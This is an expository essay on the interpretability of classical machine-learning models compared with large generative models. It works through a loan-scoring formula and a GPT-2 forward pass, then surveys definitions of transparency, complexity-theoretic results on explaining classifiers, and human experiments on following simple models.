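# How well developers understand classical machine-learning models and generative AI

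## Classical and generative models, and what it means to understand one

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function fitted to data. A developer chooses the function's general form and leaves some of its numbers, called weights or parameters, unset. The developer then runs a procedure called training, which adjusts the weights until the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, and together with the function's form they determine what the model computes for any input.

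Classical models have little or no layered structure. Examples are a weighted sum of a few measurements, a short tree of yes-or-no questions, and a table of word counts. Deep models are neural networks with many layers. Each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs, and nobody has named the quantities in between. The systems behind ChatGPT and Gemini are deep models with billions of weights. They are also generative models because they produce new text or images, whereas a credit-scoring model or a spam filter only rates its input.

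The developer of a classical model can often tell how it reaches an output by inspecting it. Developers of large generative models say they cannot do this, even though they built the models and have every weight. Whether they are right depends largely on what counts as understanding a model. The usual term is interpretability, the degree to which a person can understand how a model turns its input into its output. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers used the term in a quasi-mathematical way without ever agreeing on its meaning. An arithmetic example will make the definitions easier to follow.

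### A loan score worked by hand

Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will fail to repay. The lender has records of past loans, with the outcome of each, and fits a logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted facts about an applicant and converts the sum into a probability. Training yields this formula (the numbers are invented):

log-odds of default = −2 + 0.8 × missed payments − 0.5 × years in job + 1.5 × debt-to-income ratio

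The log-odds is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of default. A log-odds of s corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−s).

For an applicant with two missed payments, three years in the job and a debt-to-income ratio of 0.6, the sum is −2 + 1.6 − 1.5 + 0.9 = −1.0, which is a 27% risk. With one fewer missed payment, the sum is −1.8 and the risk is 14%. A loan officer can also work backwards from the lender's limit. If the lender refuses anyone above 20%, the log-odds must be no higher than about −1.39, so the first applicant's are 0.39 too high. A little over nine more months in the job would bring them down to the limit, and so would a fall in the debt ratio from 0.6 to 0.34.

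*ML interpretability* (Räz, 2024), a philosophical study of the simplest models, points to several properties of a linear model that help explain why this feels like understanding and not just calculation. Each weight directly gives how strongly one input counts. The contributions add up without interacting. The same change in an input produces the same change in the output everywhere, so a person who understands the function at one point understands all of it. In the loan score, this last property holds for the log-odds but not for the percentage. Removing a missed payment took 13 points off the risk above, but an applicant who starts at a log-odds of +1.0 would drop 18 points, from 73% to 55%. Anyone who knows about this small complication can allow for it.

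A decision tree is also readable, but in a different way. Its first split might separate applicants with more than one missed payment from the rest, and its second might divide the first group by years in the job. Every applicant who ends up in the same final group gets the same prediction. One understands a tree from the top down, by seeing how it divides the applicants, because the function's behaviour in one group doesn't show how it behaves in another. Räz concludes that there is more than one kind of interpretability, even among the models that are easiest to interpret. He also thinks that interpretability comes in degrees, and that it falls as models take more inputs and trees get larger.

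The loan score is a simplified example of a kind of model that lenders use. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains credit models with logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason, according to a company document that Lipton cites. The models' inputs include the average age of an applicant's accounts, the debt ratio and the number of late payments.

### One word from a transformer

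Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Nearly all current language models use the transformer, a neural-network design from 2017. *Transformer Explainer* (2024) presents a web page where anyone can watch a small language model, GPT-2, at work. Cho, Kim and colleagues chose GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, partly because its architecture resembles that of much later models. One of the page's sample phrases is "Data visualization empowers".

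Software first cuts the phrase into tokens, which can be whole words or fragments: "Data", "visualization", "em", "powers". The cuts need not fall between meaningful parts of a word. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the identification numbers 359, 71 and 66291. Each identification number corresponds to a row in a large table. That row is a list of numbers called the token's embedding. In the smallest version of GPT-2, the list has 768 entries. Because word order matters, the model adds a second list that encodes the token's position.

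The lists then pass through twelve blocks, which have the same structure but different weights. Each block has two parts. The first is attention, which moves information between tokens. The model multiplies each token's list by three matrices of weights to get three shorter lists, called a query, a key and a value. To update "powers", the model multiplies its query entry by entry with the key of each token so far, including its own, and adds up the products to get one score per token. Suppose that, after some rescaling, the scores for the four tokens are 1, 3, 0 and 2 (again, invented numbers). Softmax raises e to each score and divides by the total, which gives shares of 9%, 64%, 3% and 24%. The model mixes the four values in those proportions, multiplies the result by one more matrix and uses it to update the list for "powers", which now includes information drawn mostly from "visualization".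 Each block of the smallest GPT-2 runs twelve of these operations, called attention heads, side by side.

The second part of the block, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's list by a matrix, passes each result through a simple curve that flattens negative values, multiplies by another matrix, and adds the result to the original list. The units between the two matrices are the neurons, and each outputs one number per token. *VISIT* (2023), a study of how information flows through GPT-2, describes the token's running list as a stream that every block reads from and writes to.

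After the last block, the model takes the list for the final token, normalises it and multiplies it by a decoding matrix. This gives one score for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025), which works through the mathematics of a one-block transformer, points out that the output is always a whole distribution and that different sampling rules can pick a token from it. One common setting, temperature, divides the scores before softmax. If three candidates have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top one has a probability of 67% at a temperature of 1 and 87% at a temperature of 0.5. The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

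These steps are public and fully known. A person could in principle carry them out with a pencil, though GPT-2's smallest version has about 124 million weights, so a single token would take around four years at one multiplication a second. At the end, she would have the right probabilities but still be unable to explain why the model gave "people" a higher probability than "machines".

She loses track of what the numbers mean almost at once, at the embedding. In the loan score, the number 1.6 is the contribution of two missed payments. In GPT-2, the three-hundredth entry in the list for "powers" after the seventh block is just as exact, but nobody gave it a meaning that she could look up in a specification. Training produced the weights behind it because they reduced the error in predicting text. She also can't isolate the number's effect, because the curve in the MLP and the shares in the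 attention heads make that effect depend on many other numbers. Replacing "Data" with "Poor" changes the shares in every block. A single neuron may also respond to several unrelated concepts, possibly because networks store more concepts than they have neurons, a hypothesis known as superposition.

Keller and Eisenmann offer the kind of sentence she would like to write. They suggest that the list for "bat" might begin with features of both sport and animals, then lose the animal features if "baseball" appears earlier in the text. This is an intelligible account of what a transformer might be doing, but the arithmetic alone doesn't provide it, and finding out whether it is true of a given model takes research on that model.

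In a study with 90 participants, Cho and colleagues found that their tool gave non-experts a better grasp of transformers than a blog post or a video did. Those participants learned the walk-through above, which is real knowledge and applies to every transformer of this type.

### What each developer has in hand

Set side by side, the two developers have nearly the same kinds of documents on file.

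| | Loan score | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Past loans, in named columns | Text largely from the internet, more than anyone could read |
| Architecture | A weighted sum | Transformer blocks, known down to the last matrix |
| Training procedure | Fit the sum to recorded defaults | Predict the next token, then further tuning on instructions and human ratings |
| Weights | Four numbers, each with a meaning | Billions of numbers, very few with a known meaning |
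| The procedure that training produced | The weighted sum itself | Known in fragments |

The two models differ in the last row. Someone who has the loan score's formula and weights has nothing further to learn about the model, because the formula is the procedure. There is more to find out about the language model, because its formula is a general recipe into which training has put something specific.

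Keller and Eisenmann use a framework from the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that one must analyse an information-processing system at three levels: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses to solve it, and the physical system that carries out the procedure. Computer hardware is well understood, and developers specify the training objective themselves. Keller and Eisenmann grant that the algorithm from input text to output text is also well defined, as a series of matrix multiplications, but they report that researchers keep failing to predict from the objective, data and architecture what the resulting models can do.

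"Algorithm" can mean either the code that runs a model or the procedure encoded in its weights, and the two are easily confused. The code that runs a transformer is the same whether its weights come from training on English, training on chess games or a random-number generator, so a developer can know the code without knowing what a particular model does with its input. Developers don't know the procedure in the weights, and Keller and Eisenmann judge that the methods for recovering it so far explain only a narrow subset of capabilities, prompts or neurons.

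The difficulty of understanding transformers seems to come from their size and from what training does with it, not from the design itself. *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (2026) follows a transformer so small that one can plot its internal lists as points on a page. The model continues a sequence of digits and plus signs. The attention output pushes the point for every digit into the region of the plot where a plus sign is the most likely next token, and the final plus sign in the sequence leads to a 6, which is correct. The model has queries, keys, values and softmax, and a reader can follow each of them. This toy demonstration gives no assurance that the same method would work on anything much larger, but it does show that no ingredient of the transformer is unreadable in itself.

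### Shallow or deep, predictive or generative

The loan score is a shallow model that rates applicants, while a large language model is a deep model that writes text. People often conflate these two differences and speak as if generating things were what makes a model hard to understand. Examining a shallow model that generates and a deep model that doesn't can test whether this is true.

A simple generative model can be built by counting word pairs. *Language Modeling*, a set of lecture slides by Jurafsky, gives the whole model in one line: the probability that word B follows word A is the number of times the pair "A B" occurs in some text, divided by the number of times A occurs. The slides use three sentences as an example: "I am Sam", "Sam I am", and "I do not like green eggs and ham". Two of the three begin with "I", so the model starts a sentence with "I" two times in three. "I" occurs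 three times, twice before "am" and once before "do". "Am" occurs twice, once before "Sam" and once at the end of a sentence. *Basic (N-Gram) Language Models*, a set of course notes, lists the same values. To generate text, one draws a first word, then keeps drawing the next word based on the current one until the draw is "end of sentence". The sentence "I am Sam" then has a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or one in nine. The model can also produce a sentence that is not among the three, "I am", with a probability of two in nine, and one can trace exactly how.

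The model's output can still be traced when the model is built from real data. The same course notes use 9,222 sentences from people asking about restaurants in Berkeley, in which "i want" occurs 827 times and "i eat" 9 times. Those two counts fully explain why the model writes "want" after "i" about 92 times as often as "eat".

Such models are older than most of computing. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, generated English using only a book. For pairs of letters, he opened the book at random and wrote down a letter. He then opened it at another page, read until he met that letter, and wrote down the one after it, repeating the process with each new letter. A similar procedure with words produced a passage that includes "attack on an English writer that the character of this", ten words that he thought not at all unreasonable. He would have liked to use longer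 contexts, but the labour became enormous.

A word-pair model is readable, but it predicts each word from only the one before it. Jurafsky gives the example of a sentence about a computer that someone had put in a machine room on the fifth floor and that then crashed. Thirteen words separate "computer" from "crashed", so the model has to predict "crashed" from "floor" alone. Counting longer runs of words helps somewhat. *N-gram Language Models*, the relevant chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2025), opens with a sentence from a model of Jane Austen's prose that uses runs of three words. The sentence starts well ("You are uniformly charming!") but soon arrives at "a smile of associating". Although count-based models were readable, they lost out to deep networks because they wrote and translated badly. By 2015, Keller and Eisenmann write, deep networks had overtaken them in tasks such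 as machine translation.

The opposite case is a deep network that sorts photographs into categories. It outputs only a label, and its developer may have every weight. Thomas Fel, who studies large vision models at Harvard's Kempner Institute, told the Harvard Gazette, in *‘A beautiful puzzle’*, that he prefers to think of them as a glass box instead of a black one: "We can see it, we just don't know what it means yet." Some of the models he has in mind also generate images, but his remark is about how a network represents the images it is given, and that problem is fully present in a pure classifier.

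Lipton notes that researchers have made these classifiers mislabel images by changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice. One popular aid to understanding such models is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that would most change the output if altered. It is a post-hoc explanation, which means that a separate method produces it after the output and that it may not match what the model computed. Lipton warns that a saliency map holds only locally, so moving a single pixel can yield a very different map. In the loan score, by contrast, a missed payment has the same effect on the log-odds, 0.8, for everyone.

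So models are hard to understand mostly because of their depth and the scale that usually comes with it. Generation adds some difficulty too. A classifier picks from a fixed set of labels, while a text generator uses each of its outputs as part of the next input, so a small early difference can change the rest of the text. But predicting and generating are closely related, since a language model is a predictor and produces text only when someone samples from its prediction and feeds the result back in. "Generative AI" now nearly always means a large deep model because those are the generators people currently find worth building.

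### Three senses of transparency

Lipton proposed replacing vague talk of interpretable models with separate, checkable claims. He distinguished three senses in which a model can be transparent.

- **Simulatability**: a person can contemplate the entire model at once. More exactly, she can take the input and the weights and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction.
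- **Decomposability**: each part of the model, meaning each input, each weight and each calculation, has an intuitive explanation.
- **Algorithmic transparency**: people understand the training algorithm. They can prove, for instance, that it will converge, and converge to a unique solution.

The loan score does well on all of these criteria. A person can compute it in a minute, its parts have plain descriptions, and with ordinary data the fitting procedure has one best answer. A large language model does badly on all of them. Lipton wrote that training methods for deep networks are demonstrably powerful, but that researchers do not understand how they work and cannot guarantee in advance that they will work on a new problem.

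Some models fall in between. A word-pair model with a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 100 million possible pairs, so nobody can take in the whole table, yet looking up one prediction takes seconds. Lipton noticed the same thing about decision trees, where the size of the tree can grow much faster than the path from top to bottom, and suggested that simulatability may be two properties. He concluded that a linear model with thousands of inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a very deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network, so a classical model is not necessarily a readable one.

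His second complaint about linear models was that, to match the accuracy of deep networks, they often need inputs that experts have engineered so heavily that they are no longer intelligible. Deep networks tend to work on raw or nearly raw data, such as pixels or words, which at least mean something to a reader. The weights of a linear model can also mislead. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. Räz accepts these facts, but argues that someone who misreads such a weight has used the model to draw a wrong conclusion about the world, and may still understand the model itself perfectly well. That seems right, and it matters here because a developer who claims to understand a scorecard isn't claiming to know what causes people to default.

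Later authors have kept Lipton's terms but changed their meanings. A widely used survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), nests the three properties, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This does not follow from Lipton's definitions. If the columns of the loan score were renamed V1, V2 and V3, anyone could still compute the risk in a minute, but nobody without the key could explain what a weight is for. The nesting holds in the survey because it defines simulatability more strictly, requiring that a person be able to reason about the model as a whole.

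In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of inherently interpretable models, a model is algorithmically transparent if the mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. This definition leaves out the training algorithm, which Lipton's included. Anyone can download GPT-2's weights and follow every multiplication, so the model is algorithmically transparent by the newer definition but not by Lipton's. Two people could therefore agree on all the facts about GPT-2 and still disagree about whether developers understand it. Lipton had more or less this worry when he asked that anyone making a claim about interpretability first define the term.

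The woman with the pencil could spend four years working through GPT-2's calculations and still not understand the model, a gap that none of the three senses quite covers. Räz draws on philosophers of science for a better test, in which a person grasps a model to the extent that she can anticipate, without calculating, how the output would change if the input changed. The loan officer passes this test because she knows that another missed payment makes the result worse and roughly by how much. The test also allows for partial understanding, which suits large models because their developers can anticipate some of their behaviour but not the rest.

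### Three sources of opacity

Transparency concerns what it would take to understand a model. Jenna Burrell, a sociologist then at the University of California, Berkeley, instead examined why people fail to understand models. In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), she distinguished three sources of opacity.

One reason a system can be hard to understand is deliberate secrecy, where a company or a state withholds how it works. The standard example is COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Another reason is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code and mathematics. The third is the scale and complexity of machine learning itself. The mathematics of a model with very many interacting quantities does not match the way people reason, and even a specialist with full access gets stuck.

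A rejected loan applicant may not understand the lender's scoring formula because the lender keeps it secret, or because the lender discloses it but the applicant lacks the mathematics to read it. The lender understands the formula in both cases. An applicant who finds the score and a chatbot equally hard to understand cannot conclude that their developers understand them equally well.

Secrecy and illiteracy keep particular outsiders from understanding a model, and disclosure or teaching can remove them. Complexity affects the model's owner too. A customer of a company that keeps its language model's weights private may face all three obstacles. If the company published everything, the customer would know as much as its engineers but still not know what the weights do.

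## What proofs say about which models are easier to explain

The loan score and the word from GPT-2 suggest that linear models are easier to explain than deep ones, but two examples can't establish that for whole classes of models. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) looked for a version of the claim that they could prove. They proposed to call one class of models more interpretable than another if a computer needs less work to answer questions about why a model gave a particular output. They compared the work using complexity classes, which group problems by how fast the work grows as the problem gets larger. The more interpretable models are those for which the question falls into an easier class.

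Which class of models is easier to explain can depend on the question being asked. The comparison also assumes that whoever asks has the complete model, so it doesn't measure any difficulty caused by secrecy. Barceló and colleagues considered only classifiers whose inputs and output are all yes or no, to keep the mathematics simple.

### Three questions about an output

Barceló and colleagues imagine a journal that uses software to reject papers, and an author who wants to know why hers was rejected. The editor might reply that the paper would have been accepted with a better motivation and two fewer formulas. This answers what we can call the flip question: what is the smallest number of inputs that must change to reverse the output?

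The editor might instead reply that the software rejects any paper that has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, whatever else is in it. This answers the guarantee question, which is to find the smallest set of inputs whose current values determine the output, whatever values the other inputs take. Researchers call any set that determines the output in this way a sufficient reason, even if a smaller one exists.

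Or the editor might say that only one in twenty papers that don't cite the journal gets in. This explanation depends on the count question: if some of the inputs are fixed, how many of the ways to fill in the rest (the completions) lead to acceptance?

To see how the questions work, suppose a lender's model approves an applicant if 3a + 2b + c ≥ 3, where a, b and c are each 1 for yes or 0 for no. An applicant with a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0 scores 5, so the model approves her.

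- **Flip:** changing a brings the total down to 2, so one change is enough. Changing only b leaves it at 3, and changing only c raises it to 6, so neither of those reverses the output.
- **Guarantee:** a alone settles the matter, because with a = 1 the total is at least 3 whatever b and c are. Keeping only b = 1 would not do, since the total could be as low as 2.
- **Count:** with a fixed at 1, all four completions lead to approval. With only b fixed at 1, three of the four do.

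### Why sorting works for a linear model

One can try every combination of three inputs, but a hundred inputs have about 10^30 combinations. A linear model offers a shortcut for the first two questions. For an approved applicant, each input gets a score for how much it supports the approval, which is its weight if the input is 1 and minus its weight if the input is 0. In the example, a scores 3 and b scores 2, while c scores −1 because changing it from 0 to 1 would only make approval safer. The next step is to sort the inputs by score.

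One can answer the flip question by changing the inputs from the top of the list downwards until the total falls below the threshold. No other method needs fewer changes, because swapping any input in a different set of the same size for a higher-scoring one outside that set lowers the total at least as far. One can answer the guarantee question in the same way, by keeping the top inputs, assuming the worst about all the others, and checking whether the total still reaches the threshold.

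This argument works only if each input contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others, which is no longer true once a network has a hidden layer. Barceló and colleagues show that neurons can be combined to form any logical circuit. A common type of neuron computes a weighted sum and replaces negative results with zero. With one input, a weight of −1 and a constant of 1, it outputs 1 − x, which is a logical NOT. If it adds n inputs and subtracts n − 1, it outputs 1 only when all of them are 1, which is a logical AND. These two operations are enough to build any logical circuit, so a method that answers a question for every network must also solve every puzzle that can be written as a circuit.

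One such puzzle is to place cameras at the junctions of a town so that every street has a camera on at least one end. A network for this has one input per junction, which is 1 if the junction has a camera and 0 if not, and it outputs yes if every street is covered. With no cameras, the output is no. The flip question is then how few cameras are enough to cover every street. Three streets in a triangle need two, while ten streets that meet at one junction need only one. This is called the vertex cover problem, and nobody knows a method that solves it quickly for every map. A shortcut for flipping the outputs of deep networks, comparable to sorting by weight, would be such a method.

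### The results by class of model

A problem can be solved in **polynomial time** if the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If the power is two, a model twice as large takes four times as long. **NP** is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution can be checked quickly, as one can check a camera plan street by street, even if finding one may take very long. The **NP-complete** problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. For **coNP-complete** problems, it is a "no" answer that can be checked quickly. For example, a single completion that reverses the output is enough to refute a claimed guarantee.

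The class **Σ₂ᵖ** is above these. Researchers believe its hardest problems could not be solved efficiently even with a machine that answered any NP question instantly. **#P** is the class for counting solutions to NP problems, and researchers believe its hardest problems are harder still.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Deep networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip: fewest changes | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
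| Guarantee: smallest set | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check a proposed guarantee | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Count completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The first three questions are harder to answer for deep networks than for either classical model, as most people in the field would have expected. The guarantee question is especially hard for deep networks because there are very many sets to consider and checking even one is hard.

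The table doesn't rank the classical models against each other. Flipping is easy for a tree because one can count the changes needed by working upwards from its leaves. A leaf with the opposite output needs no changes, and a leaf with the same output can't be used. At each split, one takes the smaller of two numbers: the fewest changes needed down the applicant's own branch, and the fewest needed down the other branch plus one. But finding the smallest guarantee is NP-complete for trees. One can always find a set with no unnecessary inputs by starting with all the inputs and dropping each one that isn't needed for the guarantee, but the result may depend on the order. In the lending example, for an applicant with a, b and c all equal to 1, dropping c and then b leaves a alone, while dropping a first leaves b and c, neither of which can then be dropped. The number of such sets can grow exponentially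 with the number of inputs.

The count question ranks as equally hard for linear models and deep networks, but this ranking overstates the difficulty for linear models. If the weights are small whole numbers, a computer can keep a running tally of how many combinations produce each total. A hundred weights of at most 100 each give no more than 10,001 totals, which a computer handles easily. Barceló and colleagues also show that an efficient algorithm can approximate the count for any linear model but, under standard assumptions, not for deep networks.

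Classes this broad can't separate shallow networks from deep ones, because all the hardness results hold even for networks with a few layers. Barceló and colleagues therefore used a finer scale, which treats the number of permitted changes as a small quantity separate from the size of the model. They proved that the flip question is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. More generally, for any positive whole number t, it is harder with 9t + 27 layers than with 3t + 3. The proof limits how many digits each weight may have, and it relies on the unproven assumption that the levels of the finer scale are distinct. The result supports the view that depth matters, but only for large differences in depth, and it doesn't establish any difference between 6 layers and 12, for example.

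### One applicant or all of them

A lender may also ask which inputs matter for at least one applicant. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, studied this global version of the guarantee question, where the chosen inputs must determine the output for every possible applicant. The model 3a + 2b + c ≥ 3 needs all three inputs. Although a was enough for the first applicant, the sum for an applicant without a reaches 3 only with both b and c.

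For linear models, the global question is harder than the local one. The input c can change a decision only if some of the other weights add up to exactly 2. Here b's weight does so on its own. If the rule were 3a + b + c ≥ 3, the other weights could add up to 0, 1, 3 or 4 but never to 2, so c would never affect a decision despite its positive weight. With hundreds of inputs, answering the question means finding out whether some of the weights add up to a target, which is the NP-complete subset-sum problem. The global guarantee question for linear models is coNP-complete.

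For trees the problem instead gets easier, going from NP-complete to polynomial time, and for deep networks it drops from Σ₂ᵖ-complete to coNP-complete. Bassan and colleagues attribute this to their theorem that a model has only one global set of inputs with nothing superfluous in it. Dropping inputs in any order therefore leads to the same set, whereas a single output can have exponentially many such sets.

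Linear models are in the same class as deep networks on this question. Räz's point that a person who understands a linear function at one place understands all of it applies to the model's log-odds, but the decision depends on whether they cross a threshold. One more missed payment adds the same amount to every applicant's log-odds, but whether it changes the decision depends on everything else about the applicant.

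The global guarantee is also very strict. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) note in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that the resulting set often contains nearly all the inputs, as it did in the example, and so tells a reader little. They study a looser version, in which the output need only stay the same with some chosen probability. This makes single outputs harder to explain, because fixing one more input can lower the probability. Of the eight possible applicants to the example lender, five (62.5%) get approval. Fixing c at 0, its value for the first applicant, reduces this to 50%. When the probability is averaged over all applicants, fixing another input never lowers it, and dropping inputs one at a time works again. Earlier researchers had shown that, for a single output of a decision tree, finding even a set with nothing superfluous is NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems).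 The averaged version takes polynomial time for trees, and even for deep networks if the probabilities are measured on a fixed set of data.

### Hard cases among readable models

Rule sets and rule lists, which classify by statements such as "if a and not b, approve", have a reputation for being readable, as do trees and linear models. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) analysed them alongside decision trees in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*. Finding a guarantee or a flip with nothing superfluous takes polynomial time for a single tree, but is hard for a rule list or rule set, even if every rule is short.

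The difficulty comes from how the rules combine. Suppose a rule set approves anyone who matches at least one of its rules. To find out whether it refuses anyone, one must look for a combination of inputs that matches none of the rules. This search is a form of logical satisfiability, the best-known NP-complete problem. With a tree, one only has to check whether any leaf is labelled "refuse". Ordyniak and colleagues also prove that the problems become manageable when the number of rules is small, so the difficulty lies with long lists of rules rather than the short ones usually shown as examples.

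Combining models can also make them hard to explain. Practitioners often treat large collections of voting trees as opaque, and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) examines which feature of a collection causes the difficulty. The questions stay hard even if every tree has a constant size, but they get easier with fewer trees. For most of them, the computation required grows with the number of ways to pick one leaf from each tree. Three trees with 20 leaves each have 8,000 such combinations, while for a hundred such trees the number of combinations has 131 digits. For practitioners who want explanations, a few deep trees are therefore a better choice than many shallow ones.

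Explaining a combination of even two linear models is already hard. If one approves totals of at least 50 and the other approves totals of at most 50, both approve only when the selected weights add up to exactly 50. Finding such a selection is the subset-sum problem again.

Additive models add up one curve per input, where a linear model adds up weighted inputs, and many researchers regard them as interpretable. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) found that how hard they are to explain depends on the inputs and the curves. If each input has only a few possible values, one can list the contribution of every value and answer the flip and guarantee questions in polynomial time. If the inputs are continuous and each curve is a small neural network, both questions become hard, because even finding the lowest point of one curve can be difficult. Smooth curves made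 from simple polynomials avoid this problem.

### Guarantees about realistic inputs

A guarantee that some of the inputs determine a model's answer has to hold for every way of filling in the rest, however unrealistic. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) gives the example of a decision tree that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. Some of the pixels may be enough to determine the answer for all images of those digits, yet fail as a guarantee because filling in the remaining pixels with parts of a cat could change the answer. A common remedy is to train a second model to classify inputs as realistic or unrealistic, and to ignore any completed input that it classifies as unrealistic.

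Amir and colleagues prove that the explanation then becomes at least as hard as explaining the second model. If the second model is a deep network, the flip question for a tree goes from polynomial time to NP-complete, the guarantee question from NP-complete to Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and the count question from polynomial time to #P-complete. This makes the tree as hard to explain as a deep network on all three questions. A tree stays as easy to explain as before if the second model is also a tree, but a linear model becomes harder to explain when paired with another linear model. This seems to be the most serious complication for anyone who prefers simple models because they are easy to explain. Even when the model is simple, an explanation restricted to realistic cases also depends on which cases are realistic, and that may be much harder to describe than the model's decision.

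### Worst cases and human understanding

All of these results concern worst cases. No known method answers an NP-complete question quickly for every model in a class, but a particular model may still be easy, and clever search software often solves large problems of this kind. Ordyniak and colleagues also point out that, on any model that runs quickly, one can look for a flip by trying every small set of changes. With a hundred yes-or-no inputs, there are 166,750 ways to change up to three of them, which a computer can try on a deep network as well as on a tree. Guarantees are harder to check this way, because fixing three of the hundred inputs leaves 2^97 ways to set the rest, and any one of them could break the guarantee.

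The results also apply only to classifiers. One could treat a language model's choice of the next token as a classification and ask which words of the prompt guarantee it, but a reply consists of many such choices. The three questions also aren't about what the quantities inside the network represent, so a proof that flips are hard to find doesn't show whether researchers can identify a feature or trace a calculation.

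Barceló and colleagues compare a formal notion of interpretability with what people in the field already believe. They don't claim to have found the right definition, and they accept that most definitions refer to human understanding. A model can be easy to explain by the formal measure but hard for people to follow, or the reverse. A linear model with 5,000 inputs counts as easy because a computer can quickly sort its weights, but the smallest set of inputs that guarantees its output might contain 400, too many for anyone to keep in mind. A tiny network with three yes-or-no inputs belongs to a class that counts as hard, yet a person can write out all eight possible cases. Only experiments with people can measure how well they follow a model of a given size.

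## Experiments on whether people can follow simple models

Simulatability, the strictest of Lipton's senses of transparency, is easy to test by giving people a model and an input and checking whether they arrive at the right output. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) did this with 1,000 people recruited online. Each participant worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network, in random order. The models gave yes-or-no answers and had two, three or five inputs. The inputs had only letters for names, so nobody could get the answer from outside knowledge.

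The tree looked like a flow chart. For the logistic regression, participants used a worksheet to multiply each input by its weight, add up the products, and put the total into a formula they could type into Google. The neural network had only three neurons per layer, and participants got the same kind of worksheet for each neuron, with one page per layer.

The researchers then changed one input and asked for the new output. Participants could see their earlier calculations but had no boxes for redoing them. This task is close to Räz's test of anticipating a change without calculating. Participants spent much less time on it than on the first task, so they probably weren't recomputing everything.

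The table gives the share of correct answers among the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had really tried.

| Task | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output for the original input | 77% | 64% | 60% |
| Output after one input changes | 77% | 62% | 54% |
| Both correct | 64% | 46% | 36% |

Guessing gives 50% on either task. Most people in the field would have predicted this ranking, but the scores for logistic regression are surprisingly low. If everyone had either worked out the answer or guessed, a score of 64% would mean that only about 27% of participants had worked it out. The same calculation gives 54% for the tree and 20% for the neural network.

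On the first task, the difference between logistic regression and the neural network was not statistically significant. This makes sense, because someone with a worksheet can work out a small network's output by doing more of the same arithmetic as for logistic regression. The difference was clear only after an input changed, when participants did no better than chance on the network.

One of the network worksheets shows what participants were missing. The input a changed from −85 to −89. In the original calculation, all three neurons in the second layer had totals below zero, so they output zero. The change left one total the same and lowered the other two, so the final answer still depended only on a constant, −4.78, and stayed at "no". Only a participant who knew what to look for could have seen this without redoing the sums.

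Slack and colleagues also counted the operations needed to run each model. In one tree, an input that ended up five levels down took 17 operations, and one that ended up ten levels down took 32. Participants took longer when there were more operations, for all three types of model. Accuracy clearly fell as operations increased only for trees, possibly because the other two types covered narrower ranges of operation counts. The ranges for logistic regression and neural networks also didn't overlap, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being a neural network from the effect of needing more operations. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, some after more than half an hour. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with anything above 100 operations, which is far fewer than the hundred million or more that the smallest GPT-2 needs to produce a single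 token.

The participants were members of the public with at least a high-school education, and some of them may not have understood the worksheets. Their low scores are better evidence of what Burrell called technical illiteracy than of difficulties developers would have.

### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Counting operations treats every step as equally hard. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues instead compared different kinds of complexity in rule sets. They recruited 900 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and analysed data from 367, having excluded most of the others for failing practice questions. The rules described which foods an alien likes or which medicines it needs. Participants had to work out a recommendation, check one, or decide whether changing one fact about the alien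 would affect whether a recommendation was correct.

New intermediate concepts caused the longest delays. A medical rule set might define "high risk" as "over 60 and a smoker" and then use it in several other rules. Increasing the number of such concepts from one to five added around 20 seconds to the time people took to answer a question. Making the rules longer or more numerous added around 10 seconds, and repeating the same terms in many rules added a few seconds at most. Researchers who design readable rule sets had often tried to reduce the overlap between rules, which is similar to the repetition of terms that slowed people least.

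Lage and colleagues found that participants were slower when a concept had a name and a separate definition than when each rule spelled the concept out in full. The researchers had expected named concepts to be easier to handle. Separate definitions may make a rule set harder to scan, or people may prefer to answer a question from one long line instead of two short ones.

None of these kinds of complexity had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and those who passed the practice questions apparently coped with complicated rules by taking longer. Questions about a changed input were harder than plain simulation, as in the experiment by Slack and colleagues. Participants took longer to answer them and made more mistakes.

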